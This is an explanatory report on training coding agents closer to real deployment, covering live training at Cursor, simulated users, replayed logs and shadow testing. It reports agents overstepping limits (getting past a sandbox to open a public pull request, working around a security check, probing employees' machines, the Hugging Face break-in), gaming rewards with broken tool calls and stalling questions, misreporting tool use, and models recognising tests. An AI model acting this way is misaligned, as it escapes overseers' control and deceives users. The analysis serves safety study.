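Longer sessions also create more opportunities for harm. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmful, a session of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance of including at least one that is. The real risk may grow faster, because an agent that has failed repeatedly may have run out of permitted options and start trying ones that aren't permitted.

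### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when the company began internally using an agent that could work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of people and monitored its use.

In one incident, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past sandbox restrictions meant to prevent external access, and opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up on that step.

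OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure did no obvious harm, but it could not be undone, and it would have been much more serious if the model had published private code or customer data.

In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to obtain them. When a security check stopped its first attempt, it deliberately worked around the check. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. The evidence was in the session record, but controls that judged each action separately could miss what the sequence was leading to.

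OpenAI reports that its existing pre-deployment evaluations did not catch these failures, and that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss them. It does not list what the evaluations covered, so its account doesn't show which situations they lacked or whether longer versions of them would have revealed the problem.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it on a limited basis:

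- It built new adversarial tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. The company had found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and training them to remember improved their behaviour.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, so that the user can check what is happening and decide whether to continue.
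- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by using its records to reconstruct a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and letting the model act in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect. A session without a problem could therefore mean only that the model behaved differently that time.

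One of the supposedly minor misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before taking effect. The timeout may justify a low rating for actual damage, but the command could have interrupted a lot of work. In another case, the model explored the same user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines.

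OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It also found that improving the model's results on the tests built from incidents made it behave more safely in use. This is encouraging evidence that records of real failures can help prevent similar ones. But OpenAI didn't publish detection rates or the number of sessions, so readers can't tell how much safer the model became.

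### Coverage, reward or permissions?

When an agent causes harm in real use, there are at least three possible causes in its training and set-up. Its training may have lacked similar situations. A faulty reward may have encouraged the behaviour. Or the agent may have had access that it didn't need. These causes can combine, as a simplified calculation shows:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{unfamiliar situation}) \times P(\text{oversteps} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{access permits harm} \mid \text{oversteps}).$$

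Suppose 5% of sessions reach a situation that training didn't cover, the agent oversteps its task in 2% of those, and its access lets it do harm in 10% of those cases. Then one session in 10,000 is harmful. Halving any of the three probabilities halves this risk, so none of them is the sole cause. The calculation leaves out familiar situations, where a faulty reward can also teach an agent to overstep.

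A larger incident at OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately on a test of their hacking skills, but many looked for solutions elsewhere and exchanged messages through a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report provide evidence for all three causes.

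| Possible cause | Evidence from the incident | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training coverage | The message board put agents in a situation unlike their usual training | Add similar situations to training and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer |
| Faulty reward | Some agents had earned reward for unauthorised probing during training, and probing became more common | Repeat the training without that reward |
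| Inadequate permissions and safeguards | A shared service provided a route to outside systems, and the test lacked safeguards used in OpenAI's products | Run the same model with less access and the missing safeguards |

The evidence for missing coverage is mixed. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the message board took the models outside their typical training. But it also found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate during training and been reinforced for doing so. In those cases, the main problem was that training rewarded the wrong response.

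Impossible tasks probably made the faulty reward worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. If the unsolved tasks really were impossible, agents had no honest way to succeed at them, and OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up.

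After the incident, OpenAI ran a similar test with the instructions and agent program from its coding product, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This result is preliminary, but it is the most direct evidence about the set-up, and it suggests that the same model can behave very differently in another one. The reward could still be a cause, because the product's instructions may have suppressed a tendency that training had strengthened. OpenAI claims only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed".

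Outside commentators have emphasised different causes. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about its training approach, and quotes a security executive, Jason Keirstead, who considered the agents' access to the shared service unnecessary. Both criticisms could be right, since training can make an agent more likely to attack and network access can let it do so.

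Independent evidence about the training is limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work in total at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, but the training runs began in May and June. Claims about what those runs reinforced therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's own review.

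METR has since called for independent investigations that can go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's questions include whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Investigators could not answer these questions from a transcript alone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. To examine the reward, investigators would also need training sessions, their scores and earlier versions of the model.

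OpenAI reports that in late May, before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. Recent logs contained this warning, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July didn't know about the message board or how significant it was, so they couldn't act on it.

None of this shows that offline training caused the attack. The rise in unauthorised probing came during reinforcement learning, when the models were learning from their own new sessions. They could discover shortcuts in those sessions, and the reward made some of those shortcuts more likely. Showing that old data was responsible would require a matched comparison of archived and fresh sessions, with the same reward and permissions, and OpenAI has not published one for either incident.

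## How can training come closer to deployment without experimenting on users?

To bring training closer to real use without giving customers an unproven agent, developers can copy the production tools into a sandbox, have a second model play the user, let the new model continue logged sessions, run it silently beside the old one, or release it to staff first. None of these methods updates a model from general production use, and in most of them some part of real use is still simulated, recorded or missing.

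| Method | What is fresh | What is simulated or recorded | What can go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the production tools | Actions, states and tool output | The machine and outside services | The agent learns habits that suit only the copy | Many isolated machines and long rollouts |
| Simulated user | The agent's actions and the replies to them | The person | The agent adapts to an unusually helpful partner | Extra model calls and checks against real people |
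| Continuing a logged session | The next response | Earlier turns, and often tool results | Wrong tool results change the agent's behaviour | Recent logs and reconstructed repositories |
| Running beside the old model | Proposed actions | Nothing, but the old model steers the session | Developers mistake agreement for success | A second model on every live request |
| Limited release | Everything | Nothing | Real harm, and unrepresentative users | Staff time and close monitoring |

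### Copying the production environment

Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that training environments should resemble a user's computer as closely as possible. During reinforcement learning, the model works with Cursor's own agent program, so it practises with the tools it will have after release. One rollout can take about 50 turns.

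If developers build such a copy for the date-parsing task and include the repository and its tests, the agent will see the American tests fail when it changes the parser. To reveal the import fault, the copy also needs the nightly job, the job's settings and realistic American files. Someone has to know that the job matters before copying it, and nothing in the original session pointed to it.

Task selection can also make training differ from deployment. *The Verification Horizon* observes that researchers rewrite tasks to suit automatic checks and drop those that are hard to check this way. An agent can therefore practise in an accurate copy of a repository and still see few of the vague requests that people make.

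Rollouts at this scale require a lot of computing. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer 2, says in the interview that sessions run for five to ten minutes or longer. If sessions and training alternated, half the computing capacity would sit idle. Cursor therefore runs both at once and updates the model every five to fifteen minutes. The weights can change before a session ends, so even these fresh rollouts are slightly off-policy.

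Cassano also says that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment, and that it then behaves differently than in production. It may try tricks that earn more reward. The clue that reveals the sandbox, perhaps an odd file path, becomes part of the history on which the policy depends. Training can then change what the agent does when it sees that clue while leaving its other behaviour largely unchanged. Even if a developer penalises a shortcut until the agent stops using it in the sandbox, the agent might still use it in production.

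### Judging a web page by using it

Training in a sandbox can reward the wrong behavior even when the sandbox runs code faithfully. For example, a web page may load without errors even though its menu won't open or its form loses what the visitor typed. A static judge, which is given only source code and screenshots, can miss such faults.

In June 2026, the Qwen Team presented an interactive judge that operates the page before scoring it:

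1. A program loads the page and extracts its structure, the browser's state and the keys to which the page responds. The system also draws up a checklist of critical requirements and smaller details.
2. A planning model writes the complete list of actions in one pass. It chooses from a fixed set that includes clicking, scrolling, filling in forms and pressing keys.
3. A server carries out the list in a live browser. It records the screen, changes to the page's structure and any messages in the browser's console.
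4. A judge model examines frames from the recording, together with the source code, and scores the page against the checklist.

For a booking page, the plan might be to open the calendar, choose a date and submit the form without a name. The judge would then check whether a warning appeared.

The planner chooses all its actions before seeing the result of any of them. The Qwen Team preferred this to a judge that decides step by step, because such a judge would cost more and its errors would compound. However, an unexpected pop-up could make the rest of the plan useless, and a working page might then get a poor score.

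As a reward for reinforcement learning, this interactive judge led to higher test scores than two static judges, and the length of the model's output stayed stable. With the static judges, models learned to write more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the page. The interactive judge also reads the source code, so models could still learn to raise their scores this way, but the stable output length suggests that they didn't in these runs.

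Static judging can still be good enough for ranking models. On 671 web tasks, a static judge with a detailed checklist ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it matched the human verdict in only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. That low agreement matters more for training, because a reward has to score individual attempts correctly.

The Qwen Team also used the interactive judge to filter training data. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus made four attempts at each task, and the team fine-tuned it on the attempts that the judge selected. Its score rose on two internal benchmarks, from 78 to 84 on one graded by people and from 1509 to 1545 on QwenWebBench, which is automated. The filtered data clearly helped, but the browser's contribution is unknown because the comparison includes no run with attempts selected by a static judge or at random.

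### Training against simulated users

The interactive judge imitates a visitor who clicks, but a simulated user must also have a goal, answer questions and object. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents directly against such a user, though on retail customer service and travel booking rather than coding. They used GRPO on models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b played the customer.

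To imitate people who leave things out, the researchers gave each sentence in the customer's replies a fixed probability of being replaced with the word "inaudible". The customer's knowledge and goals stayed the same, so any change in success came from the missing text. The table shows the share of tasks that the larger agent completed.

| Training | Retail, full replies (%) | Retail, 40% masked (%) | Bookings, full replies (%) | Bookings, 40% masked (%) |
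|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| With full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| With 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Practice with a clear user helped even when the user at test time was unclear. Using an unclear user for practice didn't help any further, and on the retail tasks it appears to have made the agent somewhat worse with clear users. Small differences are weak evidence, because three runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points.

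Asking more questions didn't solve the problem either. Adding a warning to the prompt that replies might be incomplete made the booking agents ask five times as often after a masked reply, but success changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues found that the agent often failed to recognise which details it lacked. GRPO also gives every turn in a session the same credit, whether it is a well-chosen question or a pointless repeated search.

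Their alternative, STAGPO, makes the agent write a hidden note before each action about what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training uses these notes to find turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, then compares them. With 40% masking in training and testing, the larger agent's success rate rose from 74.8% to 81.5% on bookings and from 39.2% to 42.7% on retail tasks. The gain on bookings is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. STAGPO also began with fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own dialogues, a step the GRPO version lacked.

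These results give reason to doubt that a more difficult simulator is automatically better for training. They have limited relevance to coding, though, because the agent could see the word "inaudible" wherever something was missing, whereas nothing marks the gap when a developer forgets to mention a nightly import.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to ask questions before a coding agent starts work, and left the agent itself unchanged. They had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues to leave out information such as error messages, which cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to ask for information that would help and that a user could plausibly supply. When they tested it, GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full issue. With the trained model's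 questions, the agent solved 36.8% of the tasks, the same level as with questions written by GPT-5, but the trained model asked 3.0 questions per task while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

In the analysis behind the reward, a question counted as answerable only if the original issue contained the answer. In the date-parsing task, "Does another team use this function?" would not count, although the developer could have answered it immediately. With that answer, the agent might never have made the edit that the developer rejected.

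Two papers propose training whole coding agents with simulated collaborators as future work. Tan and colleagues suggest having the simulated user make a mix of helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, so that the agent doesn't learn to accept or revert every edit automatically. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests basing simulators on developers' GitHub histories and on recorded sessions with agents.

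### How closely do simulators resemble people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 recruited people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer across 165 airline and retail tasks. The tasks and the agent, which used GPT-5.2, were the same for both groups.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the agent's work easier by giving more information at once and complaining less than people did. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite and 1.0% were short by the study's measures, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. The agent succeeded less often with four models built to imitate people than with people themselves, which the researchers attribute to those models' poor instruction-following. In a small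 trial, a prompt based on these findings made some of a simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall score for resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The automatic reward also often differed from participants' judgments. Of the sessions that the benchmark's database check marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% to be successful. They judged 33% of the sessions it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some participants may have missed mistakes that the check caught, much as the developer approved code that broke the import. Whoever was right, an agent trained on the check alone would often be rewarded or penalized in ways that didn't match its users' judgments.

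Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding, but simulated developers can also reveal what they want too early. In *SWE-WhatIf*, a simulator that knew the developer's aims and had only a simple prompt asked for something earlier than the real developer had in 77.5% of replays. An agent trained with it would seldom need to find out what else the developer wanted.

It is also hard to turn a simulated conversation into a reward. *SWE-WhatIf* scores an agent by

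$$s \cdot \frac{n_{\mathrm{real}}+1}{n_{\mathrm{sim}}+1},$$

where $s$ is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and $n_{\mathrm{real}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{sim}}$ count the messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. In the date-parsing session the developer sent two. An agent that met every goal after one message would score 1.5, and an agent that needed five would score 0.5. The researchers use this score only to compare agents. As a training reward, it would discourage useful questions, since every answer counts as another message.

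### Continuing logged sessions with a new model

Developers can avoid inventing users by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI:

1. They randomly sampled users' messages from recent conversations with a released model.
2. They kept each conversation up to that message and removed everything after it.
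3. The new model wrote the next response.
4. Grading models measured how often the responses showed 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as banned content or lying about tool use.
5. After release, the same graders measured the new model's real conversations, so the researchers could check the forecasts.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For categories of banned content whose real frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Across all categories that changed this much, the forecasts were right 84% of the time.

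Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Inaccurate surroundings caused more of the large errors than old conversations did. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own logged conversations, its behaviour should have matched production, but large differences remained. The largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the surroundings had been perfect. This is encouraging for reusing logs to study single chat responses, but in a 30-turn coding session, the new model's own actions could take it much further from the recorded states.

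Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can recognise a test. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete sessions and classified 98.9 to 100% of those from each type of standard test, including SWE-bench, as evaluations. Clues included requests for a file called solution.py. The model classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for continued conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that. These figures make Cassano's remark more plausible, but a model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in one.

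Coding sessions are harder to continue because the next action may need a repository, a network service or a database. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes mock replay, which avoids rerunning the tools by giving a new model their recorded results and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. This can work for reviewing a diagnosis, but not once the new model edits the code differently.

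A candidate model tested on live systems might leak data or damage files, which are the risks the test is meant to reveal. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate tool results for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session.

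Another GPT-5.4 model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the simulation looked realistic to that model, but tool results used in training must also be correct. If the simulator invented a plausible report that the American tests had passed, training could reinforce the broken edit. Running commands in the copied repository avoids this problem.

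Williams and colleagues use the new responses to evaluate models, not to train them. Developers could train on such responses wherever a test or other reliable check can score them, much as Cobalt does with programs written from recorded histories. Neither use would reveal every danger, because a sample of logs usually won't include very rare failures.

### Running beside the old model without acting

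In shadow mode, a new model receives the same live requests as the old one and records what it would do, but only the old model acts. Suppose at turn 12 the old model adds a parameter to the date parser, while the new one proposes using the office setting. The program executes only the old model's edit, so the test output at turn 13 and the developer's objection both concern that edit. The log contains the new model's proposal but doesn't show how it would have turned out.

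At each turn, the new model's proposal is

$$a'_t \sim \pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a \mid h_{t-1}), \qquad h_{t-1} \sim d_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}.$$

The history comes from the old model, so the new one never has to recover from its own mistakes. Even if the two models act the same way on 95% of turns, they will differ at least once in most 30-turn sessions, and those are the sessions where developers most need to know what would have happened next.

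Shadow mode is still useful for spotting dangerous proposals, such as deleting files, in current work. It can also record both models' action probabilities, which off-policy evaluation needs and many archives lack. Iscan reports a trial of this kind for an agent's memory component. The system made the expected decision in 80.0% of 200 test cases, both with and without the learned ranker running in the background, because the same fixed formula made the choices each time. The slowest responses became slower with the ranker running, so a shadow model can affect users even if it never acts.

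Developers training a coding agent can learn some of the consequences of a proposed edit by applying it to a copy of the repository and running the tests. This turns the proposal into a short sandbox rollout, but it doesn't tell them how the user would have replied.

### Releasing the agent to staff or volunteers

People can respond to what the new agent does only if they really use it. The Alibaba engineers' logs show how informative use by staff can be, but they record reactions to an existing assistant, not to the model the Qwen Team trained on those logs.

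Giving an agent to only a few users doesn't necessarily limit the damage it can do. OpenAI gave its long-running model to a limited number of people, and the model still opened a pull request that outsiders could see. Permissions and monitoring have to limit what the agent can reach, however few people can use it.

A small trial also provides little evidence about rare failures. If 50 employees complete 40 sessions each without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, using a standard 95% limit. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 1,500 incidents. Detecting ordinary improvements also takes many observations. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rejected responses from 20% to 18%, developers would need about 6,000 replies for each model, and more if many replies came from the same people.

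Volunteers can widen the range of work covered. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* points to Copilot Arena, which collects programmers' preferences inside their code editors. Its rankings of models differ substantially from those of static benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues recommend a cheaper way to evaluate agents, in which developers compare them broadly with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

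The table matches the methods, including the interactive judge, to the four gaps between recorded sessions and new use.

| Method | Unfamiliar states | Untried actions | Responses of people and systems | Imperfect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the production tools | Covers states that the copy can reproduce | Executes them | Real tool output, no user | Remain, and the agent may learn tricks specific to the copy |
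| Interactive judge for web pages | Covers page states that the planned actions reach | Tests new pages in a browser | Real browser responses, scripted visitor | Less reward for longer code, but still a model's verdict |
| Simulated user | Creates new conversations | Draws a reply to each | Approximate, often too cooperative | The simulator's approval is another proxy |
| Continuing a logged session | Starts from the old agent's states | Generates the next response | Tool results may be simulated, and the user's next reply is missing | Depend on the graders |
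| Running beside the old model | Stays in the old agent's states | Records proposals without executing them | None to the new agent's proposals | No outcome to score |
| Limited release | Covers states that arise in the group's work | Executes them in real work | Real, from a small group | Users can still approve hidden faults |

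## What happens when a coding agent is trained on live use?

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has trained two models on the reactions of people using them for real work. It reports improvements in both, but it has published no comparison with training on archived reactions. One of the models, a coding agent, also learned ways to avoid difficult work because they increased its reward.

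### When to show a suggestion

Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, predicts the user's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If it shows a suggestion, the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives the company many acceptances and rejections to learn from.

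Wrong suggestions distract people, and often no model could know what the user is about to do, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used one with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the reward of the model that writes the suggestions.

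In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance, $p$, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, and one with a 60% chance gains 0.35. At this threshold, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. More generally, a reward of $1-c$ for acceptance and $-c$ for rejection averages $p-c$, so developers can set any threshold $c$. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

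Tab never has to state its estimate of $p$. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its behaviour at random and then makes well-rewarded actions more probable. The direction of the update is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code and $a$ is a suggestion or the choice to show nothing. The average on the right runs over actions by the current policy. After an update, the suggestions already collected come from an earlier policy, so Cursor releases the new version and collects new reactions. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

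Developers can correct samples from an older policy with importance weights, so Jackson and colleagues are slightly too strict when they say the method works only if the samples come from the policy in training. The weights stay more manageable here than in a long session because each suggestion is a single action. But weights can't supply a user's reaction to a suggestion that the old model never made. The reward for staying silent doesn't reveal that reaction either, since it is 0 whatever the user would have done. If Tab stopped making suggestions altogether in some kind of file, no user could show that they would now accept one.

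The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

A filter that hid only suggestions users would have rejected could have raised the acceptance rate by at most 26.6%, or $1/0.79 - 1$. The reported increase is slightly higher, so the remaining suggestions probably got better too, assuming both models served similar users. The post doesn't explain what else differed between the two models, so live training may not account for the whole increase.

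RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with open-source software. The developers modified an editor plugin to report a rejection if the user made another edit or didn't press Tab within 10 seconds. But they had too few users to train on, so a language model rated the completions instead. On a scale from 0 to 10, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9, passing the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same language model supplied both the reward and the test score, so the result doesn't show whether programmers would accept more of the completions.

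### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can make dozens of tool calls and edits in answer to one request. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how they had extended live training to it:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to people who use Auto, the setting that lets the editor choose a model.
2. The editor records their responses, and the company turns billions of tokens of these sessions into rewards.
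3. The developers use the rewards to update all the model's weights.
4. They run the updated model on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, they release the new version, and its sessions supply the next batch.

Because each cycle takes about five hours, the sessions come from the model in training or a very recent version of it. With a longer delay, the model in training would differ more from the one that produced the sessions. If each update independently changed the agent's choice on 1% of turns, about 26% of 30-turn sessions would contain at least one different action after one update, and about 95% would after ten.

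Fresh reactions also help developers notice when a change has gone far enough. If users complain about long explanations, training will shorten the explanations. Continued training on an archive of those complaints would still reward shorter explanations after the new model had become too terse, whereas people using the new model could object. Jackson and colleagues expect off-policy training to increase this kind of over-optimisation. They add that the live objective is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

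### What changed in Composer 1.5

Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares what happens.

| Measure | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28 |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13 |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3 |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the figures come from the company, which published them without sample sizes, margins of error or the number of updates behind them. The post also doesn't specify how long an edit had to stay in the code to count.

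If the percentages are relative, the change in users' messages is small. In the Qwen Team's archive, 20% of the labelled replies were negative. A relative fall of 3.13% from that rate would leave 19.4%, or one fewer negative reply in about 160. An experiment would need about 63,000 replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor probably has enough traffic to collect that many, so the effect may well be real, but outsiders can't check it.

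The share of edits that users keep can also rise because the agent avoids risky edits. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80. A new version skips the 10 riskiest edits, of which users would have kept 5. Users now keep 75 out of 90, or 83.3%. That is a relative increase of about 4%, larger than the one Cursor reports, but users have lost five useful edits. The three A/B figures don't show how many edits each version made or how many requests it completed.

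For judging live training, the most important missing piece is an offline baseline, because Cursor didn't report training a second copy of Composer 1.5 on the same number of archived user reactions. The test therefore gives some evidence that learning from users helped, but no evidence of how much of the improvement came from keeping the data fresh.

### What later releases add

Cursor has released several models since then, and its accounts of them focus on simulated sessions and other training data prepared in advance. VentureBeat dates Composer 1.5 to February 2026, and Composer 2 followed in March. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, but the report doesn't attribute any of that gain to live training.

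The tests still drew on real use, because CursorBench consists of tasks from agent sessions run by the company's own engineers. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public SWE-bench sets, and the median request is only 390 characters. So developers can use recorded work to make a sandbox more realistic without treating anyone's reaction as a reward.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and it gives no results from live training. In some of these tasks, an agent had deleted a feature from a codebase and the model had to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a type-checking tool's leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. The developers discovered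 both shortcuts with monitoring agents.

Grok 4.5 followed in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it was the first release from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI since the company went public and acquired Cursor. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording interactions between developers and agents. Training then continued with reinforcement learning in constructed environments. The large collection of user interactions is closer to the archives described earlier than to the five-hour cycle.

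An earlier snapshot of Cursor's code also got into Grok 4.5's training data by accident, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. This matters for live training too, because CursorBench is one of the tests Cursor uses to decide whether an update reaches users.

These accounts show that Cursor kept investing heavily in sandboxes after starting the live cycle, and that the Composer 1.5 test has no published successor. Cursor may still use live training to adjust models after release.

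### Broken tool calls

Cursor's developers originally discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. An invalid call provides little information about the quality of the agent's code, but discarding these examples meant that the agent could avoid the penalty for failing by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail.

To illustrate the incentive with a simplified reward, suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. An honest attempt with success probability $p$ then earns $2p-1$ on average. Cursor doesn't publish its actual reward values.

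| Chance of success (%) | Honest attempt | Broken call, example discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80 | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

A model can learn to make broken calls even if its developers discard every example of them, because training doesn't need to reinforce those calls directly. On hard tasks, honest attempts mostly fail, so training makes them less probable. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so other actions become more probable. Some of that probability goes to broken calls, and no penalty ever reduces it. In this example, discarding the broken calls has the same effect as giving them a reward of zero.

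Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by including the broken calls as negative examples. In the simplified version, an honest attempt then does better than a broken call by $2p$, so it is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

Developers could make the same mistake with an offline dataset by filtering out sessions with invalid calls, which removes the evidence that those sessions failed. But a live system is trained on the faulty incentive within hours, and its next batch can contain more broken calls for the filter to remove.

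### Questions instead of edits

The second hack involved asking for clarification, which users often want. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and a response that only asked a question couldn't be penalised for bad code, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. For the date-parsing task, an edit might have a 40% chance of being kept, for an average reward of −0.2. Asking where the program stores each office's date order is then better for both the agent and the developer. If the answer raises the chance to 90%, an edit earns 0.8 on average, and the agent should make it.

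On a harder task, the answer might raise the chance only to 45%. Editing would still earn −0.1, so the agent would do better to ask another question, and then another. The developer would have answered several questions and still have no code. Cursor's real reward function had a quirk, which the post doesn't describe, that kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. If Cursor hadn't intervened, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

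The developers noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but they don't publish the new formula. One possible fix would be a penalty of 0.5 when a request ends without any work done, which would make the risky edit, at −0.1, the better choice. But if the penalty were 1, the same as for a rejected edit, the agent would do best to guess even when it had almost no idea what the user wanted. A fix has to discourage endless questions without bringing back the over-eager editing that questions are meant to prevent.

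Tab's reward function also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion and can keep typing. Composer's users have made a request, so inaction wastes their time even if the reward function doesn't penalize it.

### Do users expose a bad reward?

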